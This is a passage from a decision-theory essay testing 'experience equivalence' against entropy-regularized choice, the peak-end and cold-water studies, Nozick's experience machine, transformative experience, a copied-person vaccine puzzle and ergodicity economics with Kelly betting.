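where πₐ is the probability of action a and H(π) is the entropy, −(π₁ ln π₁ + … + πₙ ln πₙ), which measures how spread out the probabilities are. By the rules for ordinary lotteries, V should be only the part in brackets.

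Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, justifies the bonus by distinguishing chance from choice. The independence axiom applies only to chance events outside the agent, with deterministic policies. Other axioms apply where the agent chooses:

- The ratio between the probabilities of two actions depends only on the difference between their values.
- The probability of an action depends only on how much value the agent would lose if that action were unavailable.
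- Better actions are more likely, and improving an action never makes the choice as a whole worse.

Pitis proves that these axioms lead to the softmax rule and the entropy bonus when there are three or more actions and dynamic consistency holds for deterministic policies. The proof also assumes that the agent averages over outside chance events in the usual way when further choices follow them.

Suppose three actions have values of 10, 9 and 9, and β = 1. The agent chooses them with probabilities of about 0.576, 0.212 and 0.212.

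| How the action comes about | Value to the agent |
|---|---|
| Somebody imposes the action worth 10 | 10 |
| An outside lottery picks an action with the same three probabilities | 9.58 |
| The agent picks an action itself with these probabilities | 10.55 |

The options in the last two rows lead to the same actions with the same probabilities, so everything that follows also has the same probabilities. Yet the agent values its own randomizing about 0.98 more than the outside lottery. If the history contains only observations and actions, this difference in value violates experience equivalence. The agent even prefers randomizing among the three actions to receiving the best one for certain.

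Pitis's reason is that an agent that makes the choice itself keeps the ability to deviate. This is convincing if the agent might learn something before it acts. But if it would then act differently, its histories have different probabilities, and under experience equivalence the agent can already value that difference, as with early news and the trader's offer. If it would never deviate, being able to deviate doesn't change any history. We could add a record of who made the choice to the history, but we would then need a reason for the record to matter. Pitis acknowledges that the axioms don't explain why choice is valuable, and leaves the bonus to the agent's designer.

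The size of the bonus also depends on how we count actions. In an example from Pitis, a language model chooses between eleven equally good responses, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. It picks one of the paraphrases about 91 percent of the time. With β = 1, a choice between two different responses has a bonus of ln 2, or about 0.69. Adding nine paraphrases of one of them raises the bonus to ln 11, or about 2.40, although a reader would hardly notice any difference between the paraphrases. Pitis suggests grouping similar actions to correct the probabilities, and grouping could also limit how much near-copies add to the bonus.

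The disagreement with experience equivalence shrinks as β grows. Pitis shows that the expected reward, without the bonus, never falls when β rises. In the example with three actions, raising β from 1 to 5 increases the expected reward from 9.58 to 9.99. At β = 5, the agent values its own choice only about 0.02 more than an outside lottery with the same probabilities.

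## Should a plan be judged by its end, its course or facts never experienced?

The designer of an artificial agent can base its reward on the final state, every step along the way, or facts the agent never notices, such as whether a vase was broken. People who plan for themselves must also decide whether to judge a plan only by where it leads or by everything they live through, and philosophers and psychologists disagree about the answer. Some people would also rather have a true friend than a false one even if they could never tell the difference, and this preference conflicts with experience equivalence.

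### Judging by the end

For some goals, such as winning at chess, only the result counts. Under the axiom of path-obliviousness, this is true of every goal. One argument for the axiom is that the past can affect the future only through what it leaves behind, including the agent's health, money, friendships and memories. Someone who compares complete final states has therefore already counted every lasting effect of the steps that led to them.

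Many people also care less about pain once it is over. In an example from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), you wake up in hospital and can't remember whether you had a painful ten-hour operation yesterday or are due to have a painful one-hour operation later today. Most people would hope they had the ten-hour operation yesterday. But we choose plans in advance, when almost nobody would choose ten hours of pain over one.

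*Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) gives an example that shows what final-outcome equivalence leaves out. A man with severe amnesia has two toasters. One works normally, and the other gives him an electric shock when he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he doesn't mind which toaster he uses. If the shock causes no injury, breakfast ends in the same state either way, so final-outcome equivalence also requires indifference between the toasters. Yet he gasps and pulls his hand away each time, and it is hard to deny that the pointless shock makes his breakfast worse.

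Judging a whole life by the person's last state raises another problem. Every life ends in death, so all lives would be equally good. We could instead judge the person's state at an earlier date or the state of the world they leave behind, but we would need a reason for that choice, and the shocks would still not count.

### Adding up the moments

Kahneman and colleagues use the toasters to separate two meanings of "utility". Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in someone's choices, and it is what economists usually measure. Experienced utility is pleasure or pain, and Jeremy Bentham used the word in this sense in the eighteenth century. The two toasters have the same decision utility for the man but different experienced utility.

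The basic measurement is instant utility, which is how good or bad a moment feels. Zero means neither pleasant nor unpleasant. A utility profile gives the instant utility at every moment of an episode, and total utility is the value of the whole profile. Kahneman and colleagues propose three axioms for total utility:

- Adding a stretch of neutral time makes no difference.
- Raising the instant utility of any moment never makes the total lower.
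- Replacing one part of a profile with a part that has a higher total makes the whole profile better.

Together with a continuity condition, these axioms hold if and only if we can rank profiles by

T = ∫ v(x(t)) dt,

where x(t) is the instant utility at time t and v is a function that never decreases, with v(0) = 0. So we can convert each moment's feeling into a value and add the values up over time.

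The function v determines how much intensity matters compared with duration. Suppose one treatment causes discomfort of −4 for ten minutes and another causes −8 for five minutes. If v(x) = x, both have a total of −40. If v(x) = −x² for unpleasant moments, the totals are −160 and −320, so the short, intense treatment is worse. A fourth axiom requires the ranking of two profiles to stay the same when we raise the instant utility of both by the same amount for the same length of time. Then v must be a straight line, and the total is the area under the profile.

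Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) offer a simple argument for adding up pain over time. If daily injections all hurt equally, reducing their number from nine to seven spares the patient the pain of two injections, and so does reducing it from four to two.

The theory implies that order doesn't matter, because the total depends only on how long the person spends at each level of instant utility. Kahneman and colleagues accept that the values of activities depend on one another. For example, a strenuous walk is more attractive after a morning at a computer than after a morning of tennis. But they apply the axioms to feelings rather than activities, so the effect of the tennis should already appear in how the walk feels.

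If only utility profiles count, experience equivalence becomes much stronger. An hour of music and an hour with a friend can feel equally good at every moment, and an agent would then have to be indifferent between them. An experience map that also records what the agent hears, does and thinks would distinguish between them. The theory ranks profiles that are certain, so it does not determine how to handle risk. Two people can agree on every total and still disagree about whether to risk a miserable week for a chance of a wonderful one.

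Kahneman and colleagues also limit their theory to cases where we have already decided, as a separate value judgment, that experienced utility is a relevant standard. They don't argue that pleasure and pain are all that matters in a life.

### The cold-water experiment

If people always chose what felt best, we could infer experienced utility from their choices. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, tested whether they do. Each of 32 male students went through two trials, one with each hand:

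- In the short trial, the student kept one hand in water at about 14 °C for 60 seconds.
- In the long trial, he kept the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds and then for another 30 seconds, while the temperature rose to about 15 °C, which was still unpleasant.

Half the students had the short trial first. Throughout each trial, the students reported their discomfort on a scale from 0 to 14. After 60 seconds, the average was 8.4 in the short trial and 8.3 in the long one. In the last 30 seconds of the long trial, the average fell by about 2.7 points.

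The students expected a third trial and could choose which of the first two to repeat. The long trial contained all the pain of the short one plus more, but 22 of the 32 chose it. Of the 21 whose discomfort had fallen by at least two points, 17 chose the long trial, compared with 5 of the other 11. In a second experiment without the discomfort scale, 24 of 37 people chose it.

On average, the students knew that the long trial had lasted longer, but they wrongly said it had caused less discomfort overall. Kahneman and colleagues explain this by the peak-end rule, which says that people judge a past episode roughly by the average of its worst moment and its end, and largely ignore how long it lasted. In an earlier study, people judged someone else's discomfort from ratings taken every five minutes.

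| Ratings | Sum of ratings | Average of peak and end |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 8 | 15 | 8 |
| 2, 5, 8, 4 | 19 | 6 |

People thought the longer series was much less unpleasant, although it only adds five minutes of discomfort.

The pattern also appears in hospitals. Among patients who had a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible tube, the peak-end average correlated at 0.67 with their later rating of the whole procedure, while the procedure's length correlated at only 0.03 with that rating. In a trial with 682 patients, doctors left the instrument in place about a minute longer for half of them. The extra minute was uncomfortable but often less painful than what came before, and those patients remembered the procedure as less unpleasant than the others did.

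Kahneman and colleagues call the students' choice a mistake. One reason to agree is that people who see the long and short profiles side by side almost always prefer the short one. The evidence comes from brief episodes in which people had little to do, so it may not carry over to a career or a marriage.

None of this violates experience equivalence, because the two trials are different experiences. But the experiment makes it risky to infer from someone's choices how good their experiences were.

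### Lived or remembered experience?

We could define "same experience" by what people remember instead of what they live through. The students' choices would then make sense, because they chose the trial that left the better memory. But the toasters would count as equally good, since the man remembers neither breakfast. An operation with a drug that only erases the memory of pain would also be no worse than one under full anaesthetic. The definition based on lived experience gives the more plausible answer in both cases.

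Memories can still matter, because remembering is also something people live through. Minardi and Savochkin (2019), in *Time for Memorable Consumption*, value a stream of consumption by the sum over the dates t of

βᵗ[u(cₜ) + M(cₜ₋₁, …, c₀)],

where β is the discount factor, u is the utility of what the agent consumes at date t, and M is the pleasure or pain of remembering everything before. The peak-end rule is one possible form of M. Like habits, such memories are compatible with path equivalence.

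For example, suppose a weekend in the mountains is worth 3 at the time and 1 as a memory in each of the next two years, while a new coat is worth 4 and leaves no memories. Without discounting, the weekend is worth 5 and is the better choice. For the man with amnesia, the weekend is worth only 3, so he should buy the coat.

In the same way, an extra 30 seconds in cold water could be worthwhile if the better memory later gave more pleasure than the water took away. The students said nothing to suggest they were making that trade. The extra minute of a colonoscopy is easier to defend. If a better memory makes patients more willing to return for another examination, it could prevent a serious illness and so improve the rest of their lived experience.

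### The order of good and bad times

Even if only lived experience counts, the value of a life need not be the sum of the values of its moments. In *Well-Being and Time*, the philosopher David Velleman compares two lives. One begins with a deprived childhood and years of setbacks, followed by success in middle age and a peaceful retirement. The other begins with a blissful childhood and early triumphs, followed by disasters and a miserable old age. Even if the good and bad moments match exactly, so that the totals are equal, Velleman expects most people to think the improving life is better.

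Velleman doubts that people prefer the improving life only because they assume that adults' joys and sorrows are more intense, which would make the totals unequal. He thinks they would be more likely to say that it is better for a life to improve than to decline. Adding up the moments also implies that a happy childhood contributes a fixed amount of value to a life, and that later misery can only subtract from the total. But we don't usually think that the first chapters of a biography have already limited how good or bad the whole life can be.

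Velleman holds that later events change the meaning of earlier ones. He disagrees with the philosopher Michael Slote, who had explained similar cases by giving more weight to goods that come late in life. A politician who can choose ten years of success in his thirties or in his fifties, and knows nothing else about his life, may not care which he gets. He will care if he learns that the later success would be the culmination of a long struggle and the earlier one would come before a collapse. Similarly, ten unhappy years of marriage can be wasted if they end in divorce, even if a happy second marriage follows, but they can be the foundation of later happiness if the couple work through their problems.

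If Velleman is right, the third axiom for total utility fails, because the value of one period depends on the periods around it. Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, also finds philosophical problems with how the theory separates periods and treats time as neutral. But experience equivalence can still hold, because the improving life and the declining one are different experienced histories.

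Another text called *Well-Being and Time* defends adding up the good and bad in a life and argues that the life's story matters only when it affects experience. The two views differ when someone is wrong about their own story. Suppose the politician sees his late victory as the reward for decades of work, but it resulted from a counting error that nobody ever discovers. His experience is the same as if he had won. If the meaning of his victory depends on what actually happened, two lives can have the same experiences and still differ in value.

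### The experience machine

The most famous argument that things other than experience matter comes from *The Experience Machine* (Nozick, 1974). Nozick asks whether you would plug into a machine for life if it could give you any experiences you liked. You would think you were writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. You would not know you were in the machine, and nobody outside would need you, because everyone else could plug in too.

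Nozick thinks we would not plug into an experience machine, and gives three reasons. We want to do certain things, not just feel as if we were doing them. We want to be a certain kind of person, and someone who has spent years in a tank is neither brave nor kind. We also want contact with a reality that people did not make. Nozick suggests that even a "result machine", which would produce whatever effects we would have had on the world, would not satisfy us, because we want to live our lives ourselves.

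In a later passage, Nozick describes a happy person who never learns that his friends and critics only pretend to admire his art, that his partner is unfaithful and that his children detest him. Few of us would wish such a life on our children. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Experience Machine* describes a similar case by the philosopher Shelly Kagan, in which a deceived businessman has exactly the same experiences as one whose family and colleagues really love and respect him.

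Kagan's case challenges experience equivalence more directly than the experience machine does. The machine offers better experiences than ordinary life, so refusing it shows at most that reality is worth some loss of pleasure. Kagan's two businessmen have identical experiences, so experience equivalence requires the businessman to be indifferent between a 1 percent and a 99 percent chance that everyone is deceiving him, as long as he would never notice the difference.

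Generosity leads to the same problem without any deception. Suppose a woman wants to pay anonymously for a stranger's eye operation. At one clinic the operation works nine times in ten, and at another only once in ten. Both cost the same, and neither will report the result. If she has stopped thinking about the choice by the time of the operation, her experience afterwards will be the same whichever clinic she chooses, yet she has an excellent reason to choose the better one.

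### Do people really care about reality?

Defenders of experience have asked whether people refuse the machine for the reason Nozick gives. *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers 2013) reports a survey in which 66 of 79 students said they would choose reality in Nozick's original case. But about a third of those who refused the machine seemed to ignore the instructions, for example by worrying that it might break down. Others mentioned responsibilities to their families, which Nozick had asked them to set aside.

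Another possible explanation is status quo bias, an inappropriate preference for leaving things as they are. Felipe De Brigard tested this in 2010 by reversing the question. He asked students to imagine that their present life was a simulation they could leave. When life outside meant a maximum-security prison, only 3 of 24 chose reality. That result is weak evidence about the value of reality, since almost anyone would rather stay out of prison.

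A version that told people only that life outside was unlike their life so far is more informative. In that version, 59 percent chose to stay in the machine. Basil Smith found that 71 percent chose to stay in a similar test with a more varied group. If people cared about reality as strongly as their answers to Nozick suggest, we would expect more of them to leave. But Smith pointed out that leaving can also mean losing relationships built inside, so people may have been protecting those and not just the status quo.

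Weijers tried to remove such influences. In one scenario, participants decided what would be best for a stranger who had already spent half his life in the machine and had enjoyed that half more, and 55 percent chose the machine. The share choosing reality was about 40 percentage points lower than in Nozick's case. Roughly 16 points of the difference came from rewriting the scenario to remove distractions, 12 from choosing for a stranger and 12 from making neither option the status quo. Weijers concludes that the improved scenario gives no strong evidence for or against the view that only experience matters for well-being.

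De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, suggests that people may also refuse the machine because they are averse to risk, and points to people who find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life. These points weaken the argument from Nozick's case, but they don't establish experience equivalence. About 45 percent of Weijers's participants still chose reality for the stranger, even though the stranger would have considerably less enjoyment. Anyone who makes that choice for the sake of reality values something besides experience. Those who choose the machine may also value reality, but less than the extra enjoyment.

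Comparing two lives with the same experiences avoids this trade-off. In a study by Richard Rowland, more than 90 percent of participants said that a stranger should choose a real life over an equally pleasant simulated one, but they did not have the option of answering that the lives were equally good. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a further difficulty, the freebie problem. People who are 99 percent sure that reality has no value of its own still have a small reason to choose the real life if they give up nothing by doing so. For example, a 1 percent chance that reality adds 10 units of value is worth 0.1 units on average.

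The freebie problem makes the survey answers weak evidence that reality improves a life. But experience equivalence still fails as a condition on preferences, because the cautious person prefers one of two lives with identical experiences.

Another reply, from Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, is that the real life may do more for other people, so a preference for it may be moral and unrelated to which life is better for the person who lives it. The same reply applies to the eye operation, since the woman may be no better off if it succeeds, even though she wants it to. Experience equivalence could then hold for her well-being but not for what she should choose. Because many plans affect other people, the condition would give less guidance about which plan to follow.

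We could instead include everyone's experiences in the history. The two clinics would then differ, because the patient sees better after a successful operation. The two businessmen's lives would also differ, because the people around them have different thoughts. But even this wider condition would require us to be indifferent between a museum with an original painting and one with a perfect copy that nobody will ever detect.

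People's general opinions about such cases are unreliable. In Weijers's experience, people without philosophical training confidently say whether an event can affect how well your life goes if you never experience its effects, but often contradict themselves when the event is an insult behind your back.

### Experiences we can't value in advance

Even if only experience counts, we still need to know how good an experience will be, and the philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that sometimes we can't. Someone who has never had a child can't know what being a parent will be like for them. If the value of parenthood depends on what it is like, they can't assign it a utility, and so can't compare the expected utilities of having a child and not having one. Having a child may also change what they care about, so it is unclear whether they should choose by their present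 or future values.

This makes it hard to rank histories, but it doesn't prevent us from treating equal lotteries as equal. Two fertility treatments that give the same chances of the same lives are equally good under experience equivalence, even if nobody can say how good those lives are.

Richard Pettigrew replies that we can treat the utility itself as uncertain. Suppose a woman values life without children at 6. She thinks, based on reports from parents like her, that there is a 70 percent chance that parenthood would be worth 10 to her and a 30 percent chance that it would be worth 2. The expected utility of parenthood is then 0.7 · 10 + 0.3 · 2 = 7.6, which is more than 6, so she should have a child. She doesn't need to know what parenthood is like to work this out.

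When a person's values may change, Pettigrew proposes taking a weighted average of the utilities of her present and other selves. Suppose parenthood is worth 2 by her present values and 9 by the values she would have as a parent. Equal weights give it 5.5. If life without children is worth 4 and would not change her values, she should have a child unless her present values get more than five sevenths of the weight. Such averages assume that we can compare the utilities of different selves on one scale, which is hard to justify if their values differ greatly.

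Paul objects that a person who decides by statistics about others no longer chooses authentically, based on their own view of their future. Paul suggests choosing partly to discover what the new life is like. I find Pettigrew's reply convincing as an answer to the formal problem, since people use other people's reports in most important decisions. In practice, though, if parents judge the past by its best, worst and latest moments, their reports may be a poor guide to how the years felt. Imagination isn't always better, even for familiar things. Kahneman and colleagues report that people in two experiments could not predict how their own taste for ice cream, yogurt or music would change over a week.

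### The copied person

Experience equivalence also assumes that one person lives through one history. The cryptographer Wei Dai describes a game in which this assumption fails. Someone copies you while you sleep, and you and your copy wake up in identical rooms, each with three buttons. Button A gives vaccine A, and button B gives vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. You want at least one of you to get an effective vaccine, so you press C.

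Adding a button D shows the problem for experience equivalence. This button lets one hidden coin choose the same vaccine for both rooms. Suppose that exactly one of the vaccines works, and that you don't know which one it is or whether you are the original. Suppose also that both of you press the same button because you think alike.

| Button | Your chance of vaccine A | Your chance of protection | Chance that at least one of you is safe |
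|---|---|---|---|
| C | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| D | ½ | ½ | ½ |

C and D offer each of you the same chances of the same experiences, but C always protects exactly one person, while D protects both or neither. This gives an agent a reason to prefer C if they want at least one of the two to survive, but not if they care only about what will happen to "me".

Wei Dai argues that the independence axiom makes sense when only one of the possible outcomes will happen, since the outcomes then can't affect one another. Here both rooms exist, and whether you would rather have vaccine A depends on what the other person gets, so "I get vaccine A" has no utility of its own. We can instead describe the consequences for both people together, but then pressing a given button has the same consequences in either room, and the probability of being the original no longer matters.

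Comparing C with D is like comparing the one-of-each lottery with the all-or-nothing lottery, with two people in place of two days. But neither person lives through both vaccinations, so the difference between C and D appears only in a history that covers both people.

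## Does living one path call for averages over time?

An expected value also combines several possible histories, though a person lives through only one. If a coin decides whether someone ends up with 150 dollars or 60, the average is 105 dollars, which nobody receives. Ergodicity economics, a research programme associated with Ole Peters of the London Mathematical Laboratory, starts from this observation. Peters and Adamou (2026) argue in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* that an agent should look at how fast its wealth grows along the one path it lives, rather than at an average over possible paths.

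A quantity is ergodic if its average over a long time equals its expected value. Peters explains in *The ergodicity problem in economics* that physicists like to assume ergodicity where they can, because calculations about probabilities are often simpler than calculations about change over time. Wealth is often not ergodic.

### A bet with a growing average and a shrinking median

Suppose a player stakes everything on a fair coin every round. Heads multiplies the player's wealth by 1.5 and tails multiplies it by 0.6. The expected factor is ½ · 1.5 + ½ · 0.6 = 1.05, so expected wealth grows by 5 percent a round. But one head and one tail multiply wealth by 1.5 · 0.6 = 0.9, whichever comes first. In the long run about half the tosses are heads, so the player's wealth is multiplied by about √0.9, or 0.949, per round, a loss of about 5 percent.

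| Rounds | Mean wealth (stake = 1) | Median wealth | Players who are ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.10 | 0.90 | 25% |
| 10 | 1.63 | 0.59 | 38% |
| 100 | 131.5 | 0.005 | 14% |

After 100 rounds, a player needs at least 56 heads to be ahead. More than half of the mean comes from players with 71 heads or more. Only about one player in 62,000 gets that many, and each of them has more than a million times the original stake.

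If a large group pooled its money after every round, its wealth would grow by nearly 5 percent a round. A lone player has nobody to pool with but can stake less. If the player stakes a quarter of their wealth each round, a win multiplies that wealth by 1.125 and a loss multiplies it by 0.9. After 100 rounds, the median player has 1.86 times their original wealth. Staking a quarter gives the fastest long-run growth, and gamblers and investors call the rule of choosing the stake on that basis the Kelly criterion.

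### From growth rates to utility functions

Let R₁, R₂, … be the factors in successive rounds. Wealth after T rounds is W₀R₁R₂…R_T, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

(1/T) ln(W_T/W₀) = (1/T)(ln R₁ + … + ln R_T).

By the law of large numbers, the right side approaches the expected value of ln R. Here that is ½ ln 1.5 + ½ ln 0.6, or about −0.053, the logarithm of the factor of 0.949. An agent that wants the fastest long-run growth must therefore choose bets that maximize expected logarithmic utility.

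If heads instead adds 50 dollars and tails subtracts 40, the average change per round approaches the expected change of 5 dollars. The agent then chooses by expected wealth, so its utility is linear.

Peters and Adamou generalize this. They look for a transformation of wealth whose changes are independent and have the same distribution in every period. The long-run average change in transformed wealth then equals the expected change, and an agent that uses the transformation as its utility function maximizes growth. For wealth that moves continuously, the slope of the function must be inversely proportional to the size of the random swings. Utility is therefore linear if the swings have constant size, logarithmic if they are proportional to wealth, and a square root if they are proportional to the square root of wealth. Gabriel Cramer proposed square-root utility in 1728.

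Not every process has such a transformation. If a(x) is the average drift at wealth x and b(x) is the size of the swings, one exists only if

a(x) = b(x)[k + ½b′(x)]

for some constant k. Take an investor whose savings fluctuate in proportion to their size and who also earns a fixed wage. The right side is then a multiple of x, while the left side includes the wage, so no function works for this fairly ordinary person.

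### Does the growth maximizer violate independence?

*On The Independence Axiom* counts the growth maximizer among the agents that violate independence without harm, and compares it to a resolute chooser. The paper argues that the growth maximizer's utility function changes with the kind of bet it faces.

For a fixed number of rounds and logarithmic utility, there is no violation. Give each lottery p over paths the value

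V(p) = the sum of p(h) ln W_T(h) over all paths h.

V depends only on the probabilities of the paths, so it satisfies path equivalence. Like any expected utility, it is also linear in those probabilities, so it satisfies independence.

A commenter on the essay raised this objection, and the author replied that the growth maximizer isn't always a logarithmic agent, because it is neutral towards additive risks. That is true, and so the agent can treat the same toss differently depending on the later rounds. With 100 dollars, it refuses a toss that would leave it with 150 or 60 if later rounds also multiply its wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, but accepts the toss if later rounds add 50 or subtract 40. However, two heads lead to 225 dollars in the first case and 200 in the second, so these are different lotteries over paths, and independence doesn't require the agent to treat them alike.

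Even an agent with one fixed utility function can switch in this way. Suppose it has 100 dollars and cares about the logarithm of its final wealth. If it will later receive another 900 dollars, the toss leaves it with 1,050 or 960 dollars instead of a certain 1,000, so it accepts. If its wealth will later grow tenfold, the toss leaves it with 1,500 or 600 dollars instead of a certain 1,000, so it refuses.

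Mixtures of whole processes are harder for the growth approach. Under Peters and Adamou's criterion, an agent prefers one process to another if the probability that it is ahead approaches 1 over time. Suppose processes A, B and C grow steadily by 2, 1 and 5 percent a round, so the agent prefers A to B. Now suppose one coin flip permanently selects A or C, and a separate flip permanently selects B or C. Independence requires the agent to prefer the first mixture. But there is a one-in-four chance that the first flip selects A and the second selects C, so the probability that the first mixture is ahead does not approach 1.

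Peters and Adamou exclude such cases by requiring the long-run growth rate to be the same on almost every path. Their criterion therefore leaves the two mixtures unranked, which violates completeness but doesn't reverse the preference for A over B. Averaging the growth rates would rank the mixtures, giving 3.5 percent for the first and 3 percent for the second, but this again combines several paths when the agent lives through only one.

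### Why random payment dates have no transformation

Berman and Kirstein (2021), in *Risk Preferences in Time Lotteries*, apply the growth approach to payments that arrive at random dates. They assume the agent repeats the lottery, with each round starting when the last one pays. If 20 dollars arrive after one week or three weeks with equal chances, the average wait is two weeks and the agent earns 10 dollars a week in the long run. The expected growth rate of a single round is higher, at ½ · 20/1 + ½ · 20/3, or about 13.3 dollars a week.

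To bring the expected rate down to 10, the utility function would have to assign the gain of 20 dollars a value of 15. If the possible dates were two and three weeks, it would have to assign the same gain a value of 19.2, and if the date were certain, 20. No function of wealth alone can give the same gain different values in this way. Transforming wealth changes only the amount we divide, but the uncertainty is in the time we divide by.

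When the payments are equal, the agent prefers the shorter average wait, doesn't mind a random date, and satisfies independence. Berman and Kirstein found a violation of independence when the payments are unequal. In their example, lottery A pays 10 dollars, B pays 8 and C pays 2.

| Lottery in each round | Average payment | Average wait | Dollars per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 | 1.5 seconds | 6.67 |
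| B | $8 | 0.95 seconds | 8.42 |
| 10% A, 90% C | $2.80 | 3.21 seconds | 0.87 |
| 10% B, 90% C | $2.60 | 3.155 seconds | 0.82 |

B is better than A when the agent plays nothing else, because B pays out quickly. When nine rounds in ten go to the slow lottery C, the time that B saves makes little difference and the extra 2 dollars from A matter more, so switching to A seems sensible.

The switch violates independence for lotteries over single rounds but not for lotteries over whole paths, because a fresh draw in every round produces different paths than a single draw that decides which lottery to repeat forever. It also doesn't violate path equivalence, since the growth rate depends only on the probabilities of the payments and dates.

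### Do people adapt to the kind of bet?

If people maximize the growth of their wealth, they should be neutral to risk when bets add to it and more cautious when bets multiply it. Meder, Rabe and colleagues tested this with 18 people in Copenhagen in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (2021). On each of two days, subjects started with 1,000 kroner, about 155 dollars, and watched how different images changed their wealth. On one day each image added or subtracted a fixed sum, up to 428 kroner. On the other it multiplied their wealth by a factor between roughly one half and two. Subjects then made 312 choices between pairs of gambles, each an even chance of two images. They didn't see the results, and the experimenters applied ten of the chosen gambles to their wealth at the end of the day.

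Meder and colleagues fitted the utility function x^(1−η)/(1−η), where η = 0 is linear utility and η = 1 denotes logarithmic utility. Growth maximization predicts η = 0 on the additive day and η = 1 on the multiplicative day. The most likely values were 0.15 and 1.15, respectively.

A simpler analysis, using only the 25 choices on which linear and logarithmic agents would disagree, gave weaker support. Subjects made the logarithmic choice 72 percent of the time on the multiplicative day. On the additive day the figure was 49 percent, so they showed no clear preference for the linear choice.

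Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem*, criticized an early version of the study. They argued that the analysis applied expected utility to each choice as if subjects received its result, but they received only a final payout. Subjects also couldn't work out how one choice would affect that payout, which is harder when gambles multiply. People tend to dislike unknown probabilities, and this may have made subjects more cautious on the multiplicative day. Because payouts were limited, the gambles were also not fully additive or multiplicative.

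*Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk* (Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues, 2026) reports a new experiment designed to answer such criticisms. The team, which included Peters, registered its analysis in advance. The 58 participants saw their wealth throughout, every choice changed it immediately, and the payout was proportional to the final amount.

| | Participants | η, additive | η, multiplicative |
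|---|---|---|---|
| Growth maximization | – | 0 | 1 |
| Meder and colleagues | 18 | 0.15 | 1.15 |
| Skjold and colleagues | 58 | 0.10 | 1.06 |

Estimated risk aversion was higher in the multiplicative session for all 58 participants. Personality still mattered, since those who were more cautious in one session tended to be more cautious in the other (correlation 0.44). The effect was less consistent in *The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents* (Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues, 2022), where, according to Skjold and colleagues, people became more cautious with multiplicative gambles only when they had to decide quickly.

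The new design makes hidden wealth and unclear consequences unlikely explanations for the change, but it deals less fully with the objection about the final payout. Skjold and colleagues compare growth maximization with a version of expected utility in which each person applies one fixed function to every change in wealth, which they acknowledge is a specific interpretation of the theory. Somebody with a fixed utility for final wealth can also accept a toss in one setting and refuse it in another, as the example of the agent that expects a further 900 dollars shows. The experiments are good evidence that people respond to how gambles combine over time, but they don't show that people violate expected utility over whole paths.

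### How long is the long run?

Peters and Adamou also object to expected utility in principle, because no individual experiences the expected value. Doctor and colleagues reply that nobody has to, because expected utility ranks options for one person making one choice, and the standard axioms don't mention averages over people or over time. This reply seems right. Nobody lives through infinitely many rounds either, and Peters and Adamou acknowledge that luck determines the result of any finite sequence.

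Doctor and colleagues show how much this can matter with a three-round game that starts with 10,000 dollars. Process A multiplies wealth by 0.001 each round, which leaves less than a cent at the end. Process B multiplies it by 10 with probability 0.9999 and by 10^(−200,000) otherwise. In base-10 logarithms, expected growth per round is −3 for A and about −19 for B, so A has the better growth rate. Yet B yields 10 million dollars with probability above 99.9 percent, and almost everyone would choose it. The example counts equally against logarithmic utility for a single game, because the logarithm falls without limit as wealth approaches zero.

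Peters and Adamou write that "expected utility maximisers don't maximise utility". In the bet with factors of 1.5 and 0.6, this is true of an agent with linear utility that keeps staking everything, because its utility will almost certainly fall if it plays for long enough. But someone who finds 100 rounds of this bet unattractive because the median player loses nearly everything doesn't have linear utility for the final result, and expected utility theory lets that person use a different function.

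The growth approach gives a reason to use a particular function when the same kind of bet will recur many times and wealth is what matters. It also shows that a description of one round leaves out how the result will affect later rounds. Someone who ranks lotteries over complete paths already accounts for those effects.

Growth rates leave out most of what an agent lives through. Doctor and colleagues point out that people care about consumption along the way, for example when they want to spend more while raising children. If only long-run growth rates count, two people whose wealth grows at the same rate are equally well off, even if one of them spends the first thirty years in poverty. Experience equivalence doesn't require indifference between these two histories, because they are different.

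The approach doesn't settle the dispute over timing either. If an agent can't change its stakes, its wealth grows at the same rate whether it learns each result immediately or all of them at the end, so an agent that cares only about growth is indifferent to the timing. But this gives no argument to someone who would worry throughout the game, because worrying doesn't affect their wealth.
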